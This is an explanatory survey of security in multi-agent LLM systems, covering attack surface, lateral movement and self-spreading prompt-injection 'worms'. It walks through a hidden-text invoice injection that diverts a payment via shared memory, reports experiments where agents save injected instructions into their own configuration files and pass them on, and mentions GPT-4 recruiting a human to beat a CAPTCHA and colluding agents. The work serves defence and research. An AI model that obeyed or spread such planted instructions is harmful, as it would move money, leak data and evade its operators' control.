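# Security of multi-model LLM systems: attack surface, lateral movement, and prevention versus detection

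## What is a multi-model system, and what does it mean to secure one?

A multi-model system is software in which two or more language models work together, each with its own job and each able to affect what the others do. One model might read a company's incoming mail while another looks up information and a third plans the work and assigns it. Researchers also call this a multi-agent system or multi-LLM system (LLM stands for large language model). The models pass one another text, stored notes and permission to act, and an attacker who gains control of one part can try to use those exchanges to reach the rest. Securing the system means preventing the attack from spreading this way, or detecting it soon enough to limit the damage.

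### The parts and how they connect

The basic unit of a multi-model system is the agent, a language model with a role, a memory and tools. The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns some of that text into action. For example, when the model writes a request to search a database, the software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model reads before it writes its next step. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote jointly, lists the parts of such a system as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The agencies add that some systems create new sub-agents while they run, so the set of agents can change.

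In many systems one agent, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into smaller goals, assigns each one to a specialised agent, tracks progress, and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on finding faults in agent systems, describes this centralised design as one of the most widely used in practice. Delegation means that one agent hands another a task, together with some of the authority needed to carry it out.

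The links between agents usually follow one of a few layouts:

- In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next one along.
- In a star, every agent exchanges messages with the orchestrator and with nobody else.
- In a fully connected layout, any agent can message any other.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) formally defines an agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the set of communication links between them, and Ω the policy for coordinating them. The system is multi-agent if A has more than one member. In a star, C contains only pairs of the form (orchestrator, agent), and in a fully connected system, C contains every pair of different agents. The paper also defines a hybrid, which has an orchestrator and a few direct links between the workers.

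Shared memory connects agents in ways that a diagram of their messages doesn't show. If the mail-reading agent saves a summary on Monday and the planning agent reads it on Friday, the first has influenced the second without sending it a message. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, treats shared memory as a separate route for attacks because stored information can reintroduce an influence after the original exchange has ended.

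Open protocols now standardise many of the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an AI application to its tools. A server describes what each tool accepts and returns, and the application calls the tool and receives the result. When it released a new version in July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits. In that version, the protocol no longer keeps a session open between calls. A server that needs to carry information over can give the model a reference, which the model passes back with the next request. This is convenient for developers, but anyone who can influence the model's text can presumably also try to change the reference.

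Agent2Agent (A2A) covers the other kind of link, between independent agents. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, imagine a restaurant's manager agent that reads the kitchen's stock list through MCP and then asks a supplier's agent, through A2A, to find an ingredient. The supplier's agent publishes an "agent card" that describes its skills, address and security requirements. The request can become a task with its own identifier, which the client (here, the manager agent) follows until it finishes, fails or needs more input. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, with its tools, memory, model and plan hidden from the client. The client can check the card and the result but has to trust the work in between.

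### Why interaction defines the subject

For Yang and colleagues, a multi-model system consists of participants that can influence each other by sending messages, storing information that others use, deciding things jointly or handing over tasks. The number of different models matters little, because the participants may all run on the same one. Four copies of one model with different tools and permissions therefore make a multi-model system. The definition excludes a single agent in which five different models vote on an answer, since from the outside it is one participant with one set of permissions.

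The security boundary surrounds the whole system because some failures can't be traced to any single agent. Harmless fragments of a request can become harmful when agents combine them. Reports that are each true can together lead the agents receiving them to a false conclusion. An attacker's text can pass through several uncompromised agents, none of which does anything obviously wrong, and reach a tool the attacker couldn't call directly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) attributes such failures to the interactions between agents and argues that hardening each agent separately cannot address them.

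Not every attack on a multi-model system is of this kind. Yang and colleagues propose a useful test, which is to remove the link between the agents and see whether the failure changes. If it stays the same, a single agent would have had the same weakness. If it shrinks or disappears, the interaction contributed to it. The test does not work for collusion, which cannot exist without a relation between agents. They also point out that interaction sometimes makes a system safer, depending on the models, the roles and what needs protection.

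### An example: four agents and a bank account

Suppose a company that imports kitchen equipment runs the system below. All four agents are copies of one model. They form a star around the orchestrator, and all four can read and write the shared memory.

| Part | Job | What it can reach | Security domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Reads email from outside and summarises it | The company's inbox | Correspondence |
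| Research agent | Looks up suppliers, prices and past orders | The web and the order records | Operations |
| Orchestrator | Plans the work and delegates it | Every other agent | Operations |
| Shared memory | Stores notes, summaries and supplier details | No tools of its own | Operations |
| Payments agent | Pays invoices | A credential for the company's bank account | Finance |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security domain* in its glossary as a domain that implements a security policy under a single authority. Here there are three, each with its own rules: the office manager runs correspondence, the operations team runs its own agents and the shared memory, and the finance department decides who may touch the bank account. Agents from all three domains use the shared memory, although it belongs to operations.

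Now suppose a stranger emails an invoice containing a hidden message in white text on a white background. The message says that the supplier has changed banks, and that whoever processes the document should save the new account number in the company's notes and mark it as verified. If the mail agent does this, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text that a model takes in as data but acts on as an instruction. This injection is indirect because the stranger had no access to the model and only wrote something it would later read.

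*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can fully prevent SQL injection because databases can handle commands and data separately, which lets developers ensure that whatever a visitor types is treated only as data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's invoice as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and formatting can make the model less likely to follow instructions in the invoice, but David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

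David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a component that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. A model that processes email from strangers should therefore not have privileged tools. The kitchen company has followed this advice, so its mail agent cannot make payments. But the mail agent can write to a memory that the payments agent reads, and a stranger's email gets it to save the stranger's account number there. When the next invoice falls due, the orchestrator requests payment, and the payments agent looks up the account number and sends the money to the stranger, who never needed to steal the bank credential.

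### Lateral movement

The attack's progress from the inbox to the bank is an example of what network security calls lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from the first compromised part of a system to others. For example, an intruder who gets into a receptionist's laptop may find a saved password there, use it to log on to a file server, and from there reach the payroll records. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes lateral movement as exploring the network to find a target and then pivoting through several systems and accounts to reach it. Intruders can bring their own software to do this, but using legitimate credentials and the tools already on the network may attract less attention.

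Some of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue carry over to agents with little change. In "internal spearphishing", an intruder who controls one employee's account uses it to deceive colleagues, who are more likely to fall for a message from inside. A compromised agent's message to another agent works much the same way. In "taint shared content", the intruder plants malicious code in a file on a shared drive and waits for someone to open it. An intruder can use the company's shared memory in the same way, but can plant an ordinary sentence instead of code.

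The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a similar case, in which an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component in a customer-support system. The support agent still relies on permissions that the system checked only once, at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent's account-management functions. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can then reach the ones that handle billing and refunds. Like the kitchen company, this scenario is hypothetical, and it illustrates a route but doesn't show how often attackers succeed in taking it.

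### Before the harm and after the breach

Defences against these attacks differ in when they act. In the example, the breach occurs when the mail agent acts on the hidden text, but the harm may not follow until days later, when the money leaves the account.

Prevention covers any control that acts before the harmful effect. For example, finance could let the payments agent pay only accounts that an employee has registered by hand. Post-breach detection means recognising the attack after part of the system has been compromised, as when a monitor flags that the mail agent, which normally writes summaries, has started to edit bank details. Containment stops a detected attack from spreading or acting further, for example by cutting off the mail agent, freezing the memory and suspending the bank credential. Recovery removes what the attack left behind and confirms that the system is sound again.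 Here that means deleting the false account number and finding every later note or plan that drew on it.

A filter that sits in the line of messages counts as prevention, even though it detects malicious text just as a monitor does, because it holds each message until it has reached a result. The same classifier run an hour later on a copy of the logs is post-breach detection. Yang and colleagues make the more general point that any intervention meant to prevent an effect has to come before that effect is irreversible.

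Whether a defence is early or late depends on the harm in question, so detection after a breach can still come in time. If the monitor raises the alarm on Tuesday and the payment was due on Wednesday, containment saves the money. It would not protect the company's correspondence if the hidden text had also contained an instruction to forward the inbox to the stranger, because the mail agent would have done so within seconds of the breach.

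### Perimeter defence and zero trust

Perimeter defence means guarding a system's outer boundary and trusting whatever is inside it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a US government guide, compares the trusted zone to an airport's boarding area, where everyone has passed through the same checkpoint and is considered safe from then on. Under zero trust, the designers assume that an attacker is already inside, and the system verifies every request for a resource, wherever it comes from.

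Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* that perimeter defences are poorly suited to multi-model systems. They write mainly about models on devices such as cars and roadside units, but their three objections would also apply to models in an office. The paper is a survey, so its argument rests on the structure of these systems and on other people's results.

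They say the boundaries are hard to define because models gain abilities faster than their designers expect, and each new ability or area of use gives attackers more to target. In a safety test they cite, GPT-4 got past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, by recruiting a human worker to solve it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also see defensive boundaries becoming less clear, but because information flows continuously between AI systems and ordinary ones.

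Lateral movement is another of their complaints. Agents constantly exchange data, and an attacker inside the perimeter may be able to use any exchange between security domains to move from one to the other. The kitchen company's memory is an example. Once the false account number is in the notes, a guard at the inbox can't do anything about it.

Finally, Liu and colleagues object that perimeter defences tend to react only after an attack or breach, which leaves time for substantial damage. This objection fits their list of perimeter defences less well than the other two. The list includes adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist hostile inputs by exposing it to them, and access control, which can refuse a request before anything happens. Even output filtering, their main example of a reactive defence, screens a model's text before it reaches the user. They answer that malicious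 text can leak information in the short time before the filter removes it. Whether a filter is reactive therefore depends on whether "reactive" means acting after the breach or after the harm.

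## How does adding models change the attack surface?

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in or take data out. Adding an agent usually enlarges it, because the new agent reads text and exchanges messages with the others. But some points are far more useful to an attacker than others, so a system with a larger surface can still be safer.

### Counting entry points and channels

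If each of a system's n agents reads something an attacker could influence, such as email, web pages or tool results, the system has n entry points. The number of channels between the agents depends on the layout. In a fully connected system, each agent can write to n−1 others, which makes n(n−1) one-way channels. A star has 2(n−1), because the orchestrator writes to every other agent and each of them writes back. A chain has n−1, because every agent except the last passes its output on. Going from six agents to twelve raises the number of channels from 30 to 132 in a fully connected system, from 10 to 22 in a star and from 5 to 11 in a chain.

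Shared memory adds routes that these formulas don't count. The kitchen company's star has six channels, but its shared memory lets each of the four agents influence the other three, which makes 12 one-way routes, as many as in a fully connected system. The stranger's false account number traveled along one of these routes, from the mail agent to the payments agent.

More entry points also give an attacker more chances. Suppose an attacker tries all six entry points of a six-agent system, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1−0.95^6, or about 26%.

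Agents that are copies of one model shouldn't be assumed to fail independently. They share weaknesses, so wording that works against one will often work against the rest. Yang and colleagues add that shared prompts or sources of evidence can also make agents behave alike. In the extreme case, where all six copies always react the same way, an attack has a 5% chance of compromising all of them and otherwise compromises none. With six independent agents, an attack would be more likely to compromise at least one, but would compromise all six only about once in 64 million attempts.

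*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), a study of an open-source agent system, reports an attack that succeeded in 24% of trials against one agent and 86% against seven, under a rule that lets the system act if any one agent produces the unsafe action. If each agent independently had a 24% chance of producing that action, at least one of seven would do so about 85% of the time (1−0.76^7), so the increase can be explained without any agent having influenced another.

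### Where an attack starts and how it travels

Yang and colleagues' survey traces each attack from the attacker's starting position to the harm, which shows more about what an attacker can do than a count of channels does. The survey distinguishes four starting positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, like the stranger who emailed the invoice. A user-level attacker works through an interface they have permission to use. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, and an infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the memory store or the monitoring software.

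From there, the attack crosses one or more of six interfaces, the points where information, decisions or authority pass from one part of the system to another:

- Admission is the entry of a user, document or new agent into the system.
- Message transfer is one agent writing to another.
- State propagation happens when an agent stores something that later affects another agent or another task.
- Authority transfer and action covers delegation and the use of tools and credentials.
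- Collective commitment turns several agents' outputs into one decision, such as the result of a vote.
- Detection and intervention covers the system's own monitoring and its responses, which an attacker may also try to influence.

The bank theft started with an external attacker. It passed through admission when the invoice arrived, state propagation when the mail agent saved the account number, and then authority transfer and action when the payments agent sent the money. Yang and colleagues find eight recurring paths of this kind across the literature.

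| Path | What the attacker does | Usual starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Introduces inputs that look acceptable separately but become unsafe together | External or user |
| Propagation and persistence | Spreads an influence from agent to agent, or makes it last in memory | External or member |
| Routing and role manipulation | Changes which agent receives a message or does a job | Member or infrastructure |
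| Coordination and collective manipulation | Sways a vote, debate or other joint decision | Member |
| Peer and state steering | Diverts agents from their authorised goal through messages or stored information | Member |
| Leakage between agents | Moves private information to an agent or person with no right to it | User, member or infrastructure |
| Delegation and authority | Passes a request along until an agent with more permissions carries it out | External or member |
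| Shared resources and control | Blocks or overloads something that several agents depend on | Member or infrastructure |

One attack can combine several paths, as the bank theft combined persistence with authority. The map shows what researchers have studied, which may differ from what attackers do. Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on steering or on shared resources. They also included 82 newer works that had not passed peer review and had fewer than ten citations, though they based their main conclusions on the other 115.

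### Inherited, amplified or new

Yang and colleagues separate four roles that interaction can play in an attack.

An effect is *inherited* if it still occurs when the link between the agents is removed, as when hidden text makes the mail agent forward the inbox to a stranger. An effect is *amplified* when interaction makes an existing weakness easier to exploit, or makes the result spread further, last longer or do more damage. For example, a false note in one agent's private memory misleads that agent, but the same note in the company's shared memory can mislead all four. *Composition-induced* effects appear only when agents or steps combine. Effects such as collusion are *structurally multi-agent* because they concern a relation between agents.

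*Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of harmless-looking fragments that combine into a leak. An outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks the human-resources agent who earns the most there. Neither answer reveals what any named person earns, but together they do. A filter that checks each answer separately would let both through. A single agent that handled both questions might have noticed the connection.

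Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested a deliberate version of this in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their attacker hides a template, a block of standing instructions, in one third-party agent and puts a trigger phrase in the user's request. Each is meant to look harmless. A client agent splits the request into segments and sends each to another agent, and the attack works only if the segment with the trigger reaches the agent with the template. The researchers ran the system with neither piece, each piece alone, and both. After they optimised the placement of the pieces, the attack succeeded much more often with both present and rarely with only one. Filters that inspect one message at a time did not reliably stop it.

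The success rate depends partly on how the researchers modelled the dispatcher, the software that chooses an agent for each segment. A segment about the user's account goes to the tampered agent with probability α, which rises to α + ρ (capped at 1) if the segment contains the trigger. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the trigger raises the probability from 50% to 80%. The attacker can choose ρ, and a real dispatcher may be harder to influence. The experiment counts an attack as successful when the tampered agent prints a special marker, which shows that the hidden instructions took effect but does not demonstrate actual harm.

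Yang and colleagues cite this experiment as directly isolating a composition effect, and it does show that neither piece works without the other. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of agents. A single agent with the same template would receive every trigger phrase, whereas splitting the request could send the trigger to the wrong agent. The multi-model design instead helps the attacker because it relies on a third party's agent whose instructions the client can't read.

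### How strong is the evidence for amplification?

The direct way to test for amplification is to run the same attack on one agent and on several. Few researchers do so. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-model systems. In 21 of them, a comparison with a single agent was possible, and only six made it. The other 15 show that an attack can succeed against a multi-model system, but they can't show whether one agent would have done any better. Where no single-agent version of the attack makes sense, researchers can vary the relation between the agents instead, for example by removing a channel. Of 36 works in that position, 12 did something of the kind. (Some works fall into both groups.)

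The OpenClaw experiment is one of the six. Another, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), concludes that widely used designs introduce weak links of their own.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison that is not among the 44. A single agent and 12 multi-model arrangements received the same harmful requests and were scored the same way. Working alone in a web browser, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful tasks. When an orchestrator divided the work among two, three or four specialists, the figure rose to 38%, 27% and 31%, respectively, probably because each specialist saw only a small step, such as clicking a button, and not the harmful goal. The orchestrator also refused far less often at the planning stage than the single agent did. The specialist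 teams did slightly better on ordinary tasks, so testing only for usefulness would have favored the more dangerous design.

In the same experiments, however, other multi-agent setups completed fewer harmful browser tasks than the lone agent. GPT-4o completed 10% alone, 5% with an orchestrator and a single executor, and 7% in a fully connected team. The test had only 100 tasks, so these differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign of amplification.

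The number of channels was also a poor guide to risk. The fully connected team had the most channels but the lowest rate of the three layouts on browser tasks. On coding tasks, the chain, which has the fewest channels, had the highest rate at 42.5%, compared with 9.4% for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that agents in the fully connected team could each see the whole goal and refuse it, while agents late in the chain received what looked like an ordinary specification.

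The choice of model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. But on desktop tasks, even the stronger models became more vulnerable with simple delegation. In all of these tests, a user openly asks for something harmful. Hagag and colleagues did not test prompt injection or compromised agents, so their results concern refusal and do not address lateral movement.

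### AgentLeak: cleaner answers, leakier messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a test of how systems handle private data, includes one of the largest matched comparisons of single-agent and multi-agent systems. It has 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the system 29 private fields, but the task needs only about three. For example, an agent booking an appointment needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis. Each of five models attempted every scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with a worker, which gave 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one unneeded field appeared.

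| Where the field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pair leaked less data in its final answers but more in its messages and memory. In 41.7% of two-agent runs, the final output was clean while a message or the memory contained something it shouldn't have. An audit of outputs alone would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked somewhere. The paper understates this share by describing the 41.7% as the share of violations missed, when it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

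El Yagoubi and colleagues say these figures mostly measure unnecessary sharing, which raises the risk of a breach. A private field in an internal message has not necessarily reached anyone outside the system. Attackers made little difference to this sharing, as private fields appeared in messages in 69.3% of runs with no attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attackers. The increase from 43.2% to 68.9% also compares one channel with three. The single agent had access to all the private fields too, so an attacker who took it over might have obtained them without any internal messages.

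The coordinator also received a more structured version of the task, which could have shortened its answers and so reduced leaks from the final output even without a second agent. All the systems had only two agents, and the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Claude leaked the least, with unneeded fields in 3.3% of outputs and 28.1% of messages. The gap between messages and outputs is the best-supported finding because it appeared in all five models.

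### When more agents are safer

The calculation at the start of this section gave each of six agents one entry point, but a single agent that reads the same six sources has six entry points too. If an attack through each source succeeds with probability 5%, the chance of a breach is again 26%, and the attacker then controls everything the agent can reach. If six agents read one source each and hold a sixth of the permissions each, a breach of one gives the attacker only that sixth, unless the attacker can move on to the others. Splitting the work can therefore limit the damage even when it doesn't prevent the breach, and it helps more when lateral movement is harder.

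This is the reasoning behind least privilege, which means giving each agent only the permissions its current task needs. If the kitchen company merged its four agents into one, the model that reads strangers' invoices would also hold the bank credential, and the hidden text could trigger a payment directly. With separate agents, the stranger had to go through the shared memory, and the company could close that route.

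Agents can also check one another. Liu and colleagues criticise multi-model systems for the openings they give attackers, but also list cross-validation and fault tolerance among their advantages over a single model. The benefit depends on how the system combines the agents' answers. In the OpenClaw experiment, one unsafe answer out of seven was enough to produce the unsafe action. If at least four of the seven had to agree, independent agents that each fail 24% of the time would produce it only about 6% of the time. If the seven were copies that always failed together, the rate would stay at 24%. Using different models, prompts and sources may bring a system closer to 6%, although models from different developers can still share weaknesses.

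Developers can also shrink the internal attack surface. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype to remove unneeded private fields from messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed the data. A company handling medical records might well accept the lower completion rate.

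### Agents from different organisations

All this assumes that one owner can list the agents and decide what each may do. Ko and colleagues consider systems whose agents belong to different organisations, so nobody has that control. They argue from scenarios in a position paper and report no experiments.

Agents may form teams for a single task and then disband, so a system can take on members that nobody has vetted. For example, a useful-looking model from a public repository might contain a backdoor that leaks data only when a particular trigger appears. Counting the agents also becomes hard. A restaurant's agent that asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient may be unable to tell whether one agent or twenty worked on the answer.

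A central team inside one company can issue identities to its agents and settle disputes between them, but separate organisations may have no authority that they all trust to do this. Without one, an attacker can more easily impersonate a partner or alter messages in transit. The owners' interests also differ, so an agent might withhold information to benefit its owner even when no attacker is involved. Voting is a weaker safeguard as well, because colluding agents from several organisations could outvote the honest ones.

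Finally, each organisation keeps its own logs. Suppose an attacker compromises an agent at company A and makes it send plausible but false data to company B, whose agent acts on it. B's records show a message from a trusted partner followed by a bad decision. A's records show that its agent sent a message, but not what B did next. Investigators would need both sets to reconstruct the attack, and privacy law or commercial secrecy may prevent the companies from sharing them in full. Ko and colleagues add that a language model blends its inputs, so its output doesn't show which source influenced it. The software around the model can still record what the model read before each action, but that record normally covers only one company's systems.

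Ko and colleagues want developers to solve these problems before large-scale deployment. The scenarios are plausible, but there is very little evidence on how often such attacks would work. Of the 44 evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 kept the same agents throughout, and the other two let a system create some new agents under a single administrator.

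## How does a malicious instruction spread through messages and shared memory?

The hidden text in the kitchen company's invoice passed from one agent to another and took effect once. An attacker can make an instruction spread much further by adding a command for each agent that reads it to pass it on. Every agent that complies becomes a new source, with no further action by the attacker. Researchers call such an instruction self-replicating and borrow the words "worm", "virus" and "infection" to describe it, although it usually consists of ordinary sentences.

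### The cycle

One round of the spread has three steps, and often a fourth:

1. An agent reads hostile text in an email, a web page, a file or a message from another agent.
2. The model adopts the text as an instruction, perhaps because it resembles a company rule or a routine set-up step.
3. The agent passes the instruction on in output it would have produced anyway, such as a reply or a report.
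4. The agent saves the instruction somewhere that its software loads in later sessions, such as a memory file.

When another agent reads the output, the cycle starts again.

A malicious message can reach other agents, but it stops affecting them once their sessions end and the software clears the conversation. A saved instruction stays with one agent and can make it send infectious messages weeks later, in unrelated conversations. Saving the instruction therefore lets an attack survive a period when no active conversation contains it, which would end an attack that spreads only by message.

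Shared memory does both at once, and summaries, plans and files derived from earlier ones can too. Yang and colleagues also count these as stored state. If the mail agent summarises an infected email and the summary keeps the instruction, the instruction remains after the email is deleted.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose an infected agent meets c uninfected agents, and each of them adopts the instruction with probability p. On average it infects

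R = c·p

others. If p = 0.1, an agent that meets ten others infects one, which only replaces it. Growth needs more than ten contacts. With 15, R is 1.5, and the fifth generation contains about eight new infections for each original one. With five, R is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches only two on average, counting the first. Luck matters at the start even when R is above 1. An agent with 15 contacts and p = 0.1 has a 21% chance of infecting nobody (0.9^15).

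R also falls as an outbreak proceeds. Once half the agents carry the instruction, half of all contacts are with agents that already have it.

How fast the instruction spreads depends on the length of a generation, which is the time between an agent's infection and the infections it causes. If R is 2 and a generation takes a day, the tenth generation arrives after ten days with 1,024 new infections. If the agents exchange messages twice as often and a generation takes half a day, the tenth generation arrives after five days.

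More frequent exchanges between agents can also raise R if infections last a limited time. Suppose an operator resets every agent a week after it is infected, and p is again 0.1. An agent that meets one new agent a day infects 0.7 others on average before the reset, so the outbreak dies out. If it meets two a day, it infects 1.4, and the outbreak grows.

To reach one particular agent, such as the payments agent, an attacker needs the instruction to survive a fixed chain of k handoffs. If each handoff succeeds with probability q, the chance of reaching that agent is q^k. For k = 3, that is 12.5% when q = 0.5 and 73% when q = 0.9.

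### The first demonstrations

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates an attack on email assistants that look up old messages when they write new ones. An infected email stayed in the assistant's store until the assistant retrieved it, followed its instructions and copied it into outgoing mail.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a malicious image instead of text and simulated up to a million agents, all running the same small model. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one of each pair asked the other a question about a picture from the questioner's album. An infected questioner passed the malicious image on with probability β, and an infected agent recovered with probability γ per round. An infection lasts 1/γ rounds on average, and the infected agent asks the questions in half of them, so the reproduction number R is β/(2γ).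 This agrees with the paper's derivation that the infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ.

Starting from one infected agent, the image reached nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the population, so under ideal conditions a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds. Agents recovered when new pictures pushed the infected image out of the album, so those with longer memories recovered more slowly.

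*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed the same kind of spread with text. In a simulated town where agents talked in random pairs, the instruction reached every agent in 4.7 turns when the town had 10 agents and in about 10.7 turns when it had 50. The spread depended on memory because each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. When the infected text did not manipulate the importance score, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

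### How readily agents adopt an instruction

The value of p varies so much between models and situations that no single figure is useful. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests, which used unmodified copies of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. An infected agent tried to get a clean agent to edit its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The infected agent could point to a web page, recommend an add-on package, or send the instruction directly. Each trial allowed three attempts of up to eight turns each. A trial succeeded only if the clean agent saved the instruction, carried out a test action after a restart, and then passed the instruction on.

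The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Add-on packages worked best, at 82%, compared with 51% for web pages and 55% for direct messages. No agent removed the instruction after saving it. In a separate test, all 90 infections persisted through five restarts.

Kimi-K2.5 complied on the first attempt in 22% of trials and within three attempts in 40%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 53%. Agents that refuse once seem more likely to refuse again, so an infected agent gains more from contacting a new agent than from retrying the same one.

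For MiniMax-M2.5, Zhang and colleagues calculate R = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. They measured the 0.84 but assumed the 5, which is the number of other agents each agent meets per cycle of interaction. This R counts only the infections from one cycle. Infected agents stay infected and can infect others in later cycles, so an outbreak could grow even if R were below 1.

The definition of success makes p too low for some models, because an agent can spread an instruction without carrying out the harmful part. Kimi-K2.5 executed the test action in 48% of trials but passed the instruction on in 55%. Monitoring that checks only for harmful actions might miss such an agent.

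Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied spread by persuasion in *Mind Viruses*. They had a separate language model write candidate instructions, tested how well each one spread, and had the model revise the best ones over many generations. Some instructions promoted a belief, such as the importance of whales or the supremacy of AI, and others called for an action, such as deleting files or running an unknown script. In one of their two settings, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one. The software then wiped both conversations, so the instruction could survive only in the files the agents kept. Any newly infected agent then met another clean one.

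Of the agents that saved an instruction calling for an action, 88% wrote it into the file that the software inserts into the model's standing instructions. Those agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it in another file infected the next agent in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned the instruction. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that exponential spread needs more than 1/p contacts per agent, where p is the chance that a contact passes on the infection. Each agent would therefore need at least two contacts at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

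Several other things changed p:

- **The model.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 never spread the instructions, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **The content.** Harmful instructions generally spread less well than harmless ones.
- **The agent's situation.** Agents with no task were easier to infect. Those with coding work often got absorbed in it and forgot to pass the instruction on.
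- **Warnings.** A paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely.

The last result may not carry over to other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues told agents not to change their configuration at anyone else's request, the attack's success rate across four models fell from 65% to 37%. The attack could arrive in an add-on package, which agents trusted more than a message.

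### Spread through shared files

The agents in both of those experiments could talk to each other, but those in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cannot. Each simulated person has a private assistant with its own memory, which only reads and writes files for that person. The people then share the files with each other. One assistant reads an infected report and saves the malicious instruction in its memory. Days later its user asks for an unrelated document, the assistant adds the instruction to it, and a colleague's assistant reads the result. These assistants count as one system under the definition used here because their outputs affect one another, although nobody would normally call them that.

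In the main version of the attack, the instruction tells the assistant to send each new document to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the full instruction and returns the file. The researchers tuned the wording for each model on practice scenarios, then tested it on 36 new ones, each with 3 to 12 assistants and a single infected file. They counted an assistant as infected if its memory contained the attacker's goal. A hop is one transmission to a new assistant, and the first hop is infection by the original file.

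| Model | Runs reaching hop 1 | Runs reaching hop 4 | Early R in the 30-agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 24% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 44% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 61% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 76% | 1.6 |

The first infection was easy with every model, and differences between the models appeared later in the chain. The hop 4 figures partly reflect the length of the simulation, because many chains were still going when it ended.

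The last column comes from 12 larger runs, each with 30 assistants and three infected files. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. In the next 15 steps, R dropped below 1 for every model as uninfected assistants ran out. By the end, the attack had reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those running the other models.

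In these runs, the speed of the spread was also limited by how often assistants exchanged information. The median generation lasted ten steps, mainly because assistants had to wait for their users to give them something to do. New infections appeared at a roughly constant rate of about one every two steps, rather than increasing exponentially. In the smaller runs, an assistant that read an infected file usually adopted the goal (69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model), but only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. More exchanges would probably have sped up the spread considerably.

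The early values of R are rough estimates, based on 19 to 30 early infections per model. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's R would be about 1.4. The researchers also designed the larger runs so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach everyone. An R above 1 is therefore partly a product of the design, and is weak evidence of how often real outbreaks would grow.

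### Layout and heavily read agents

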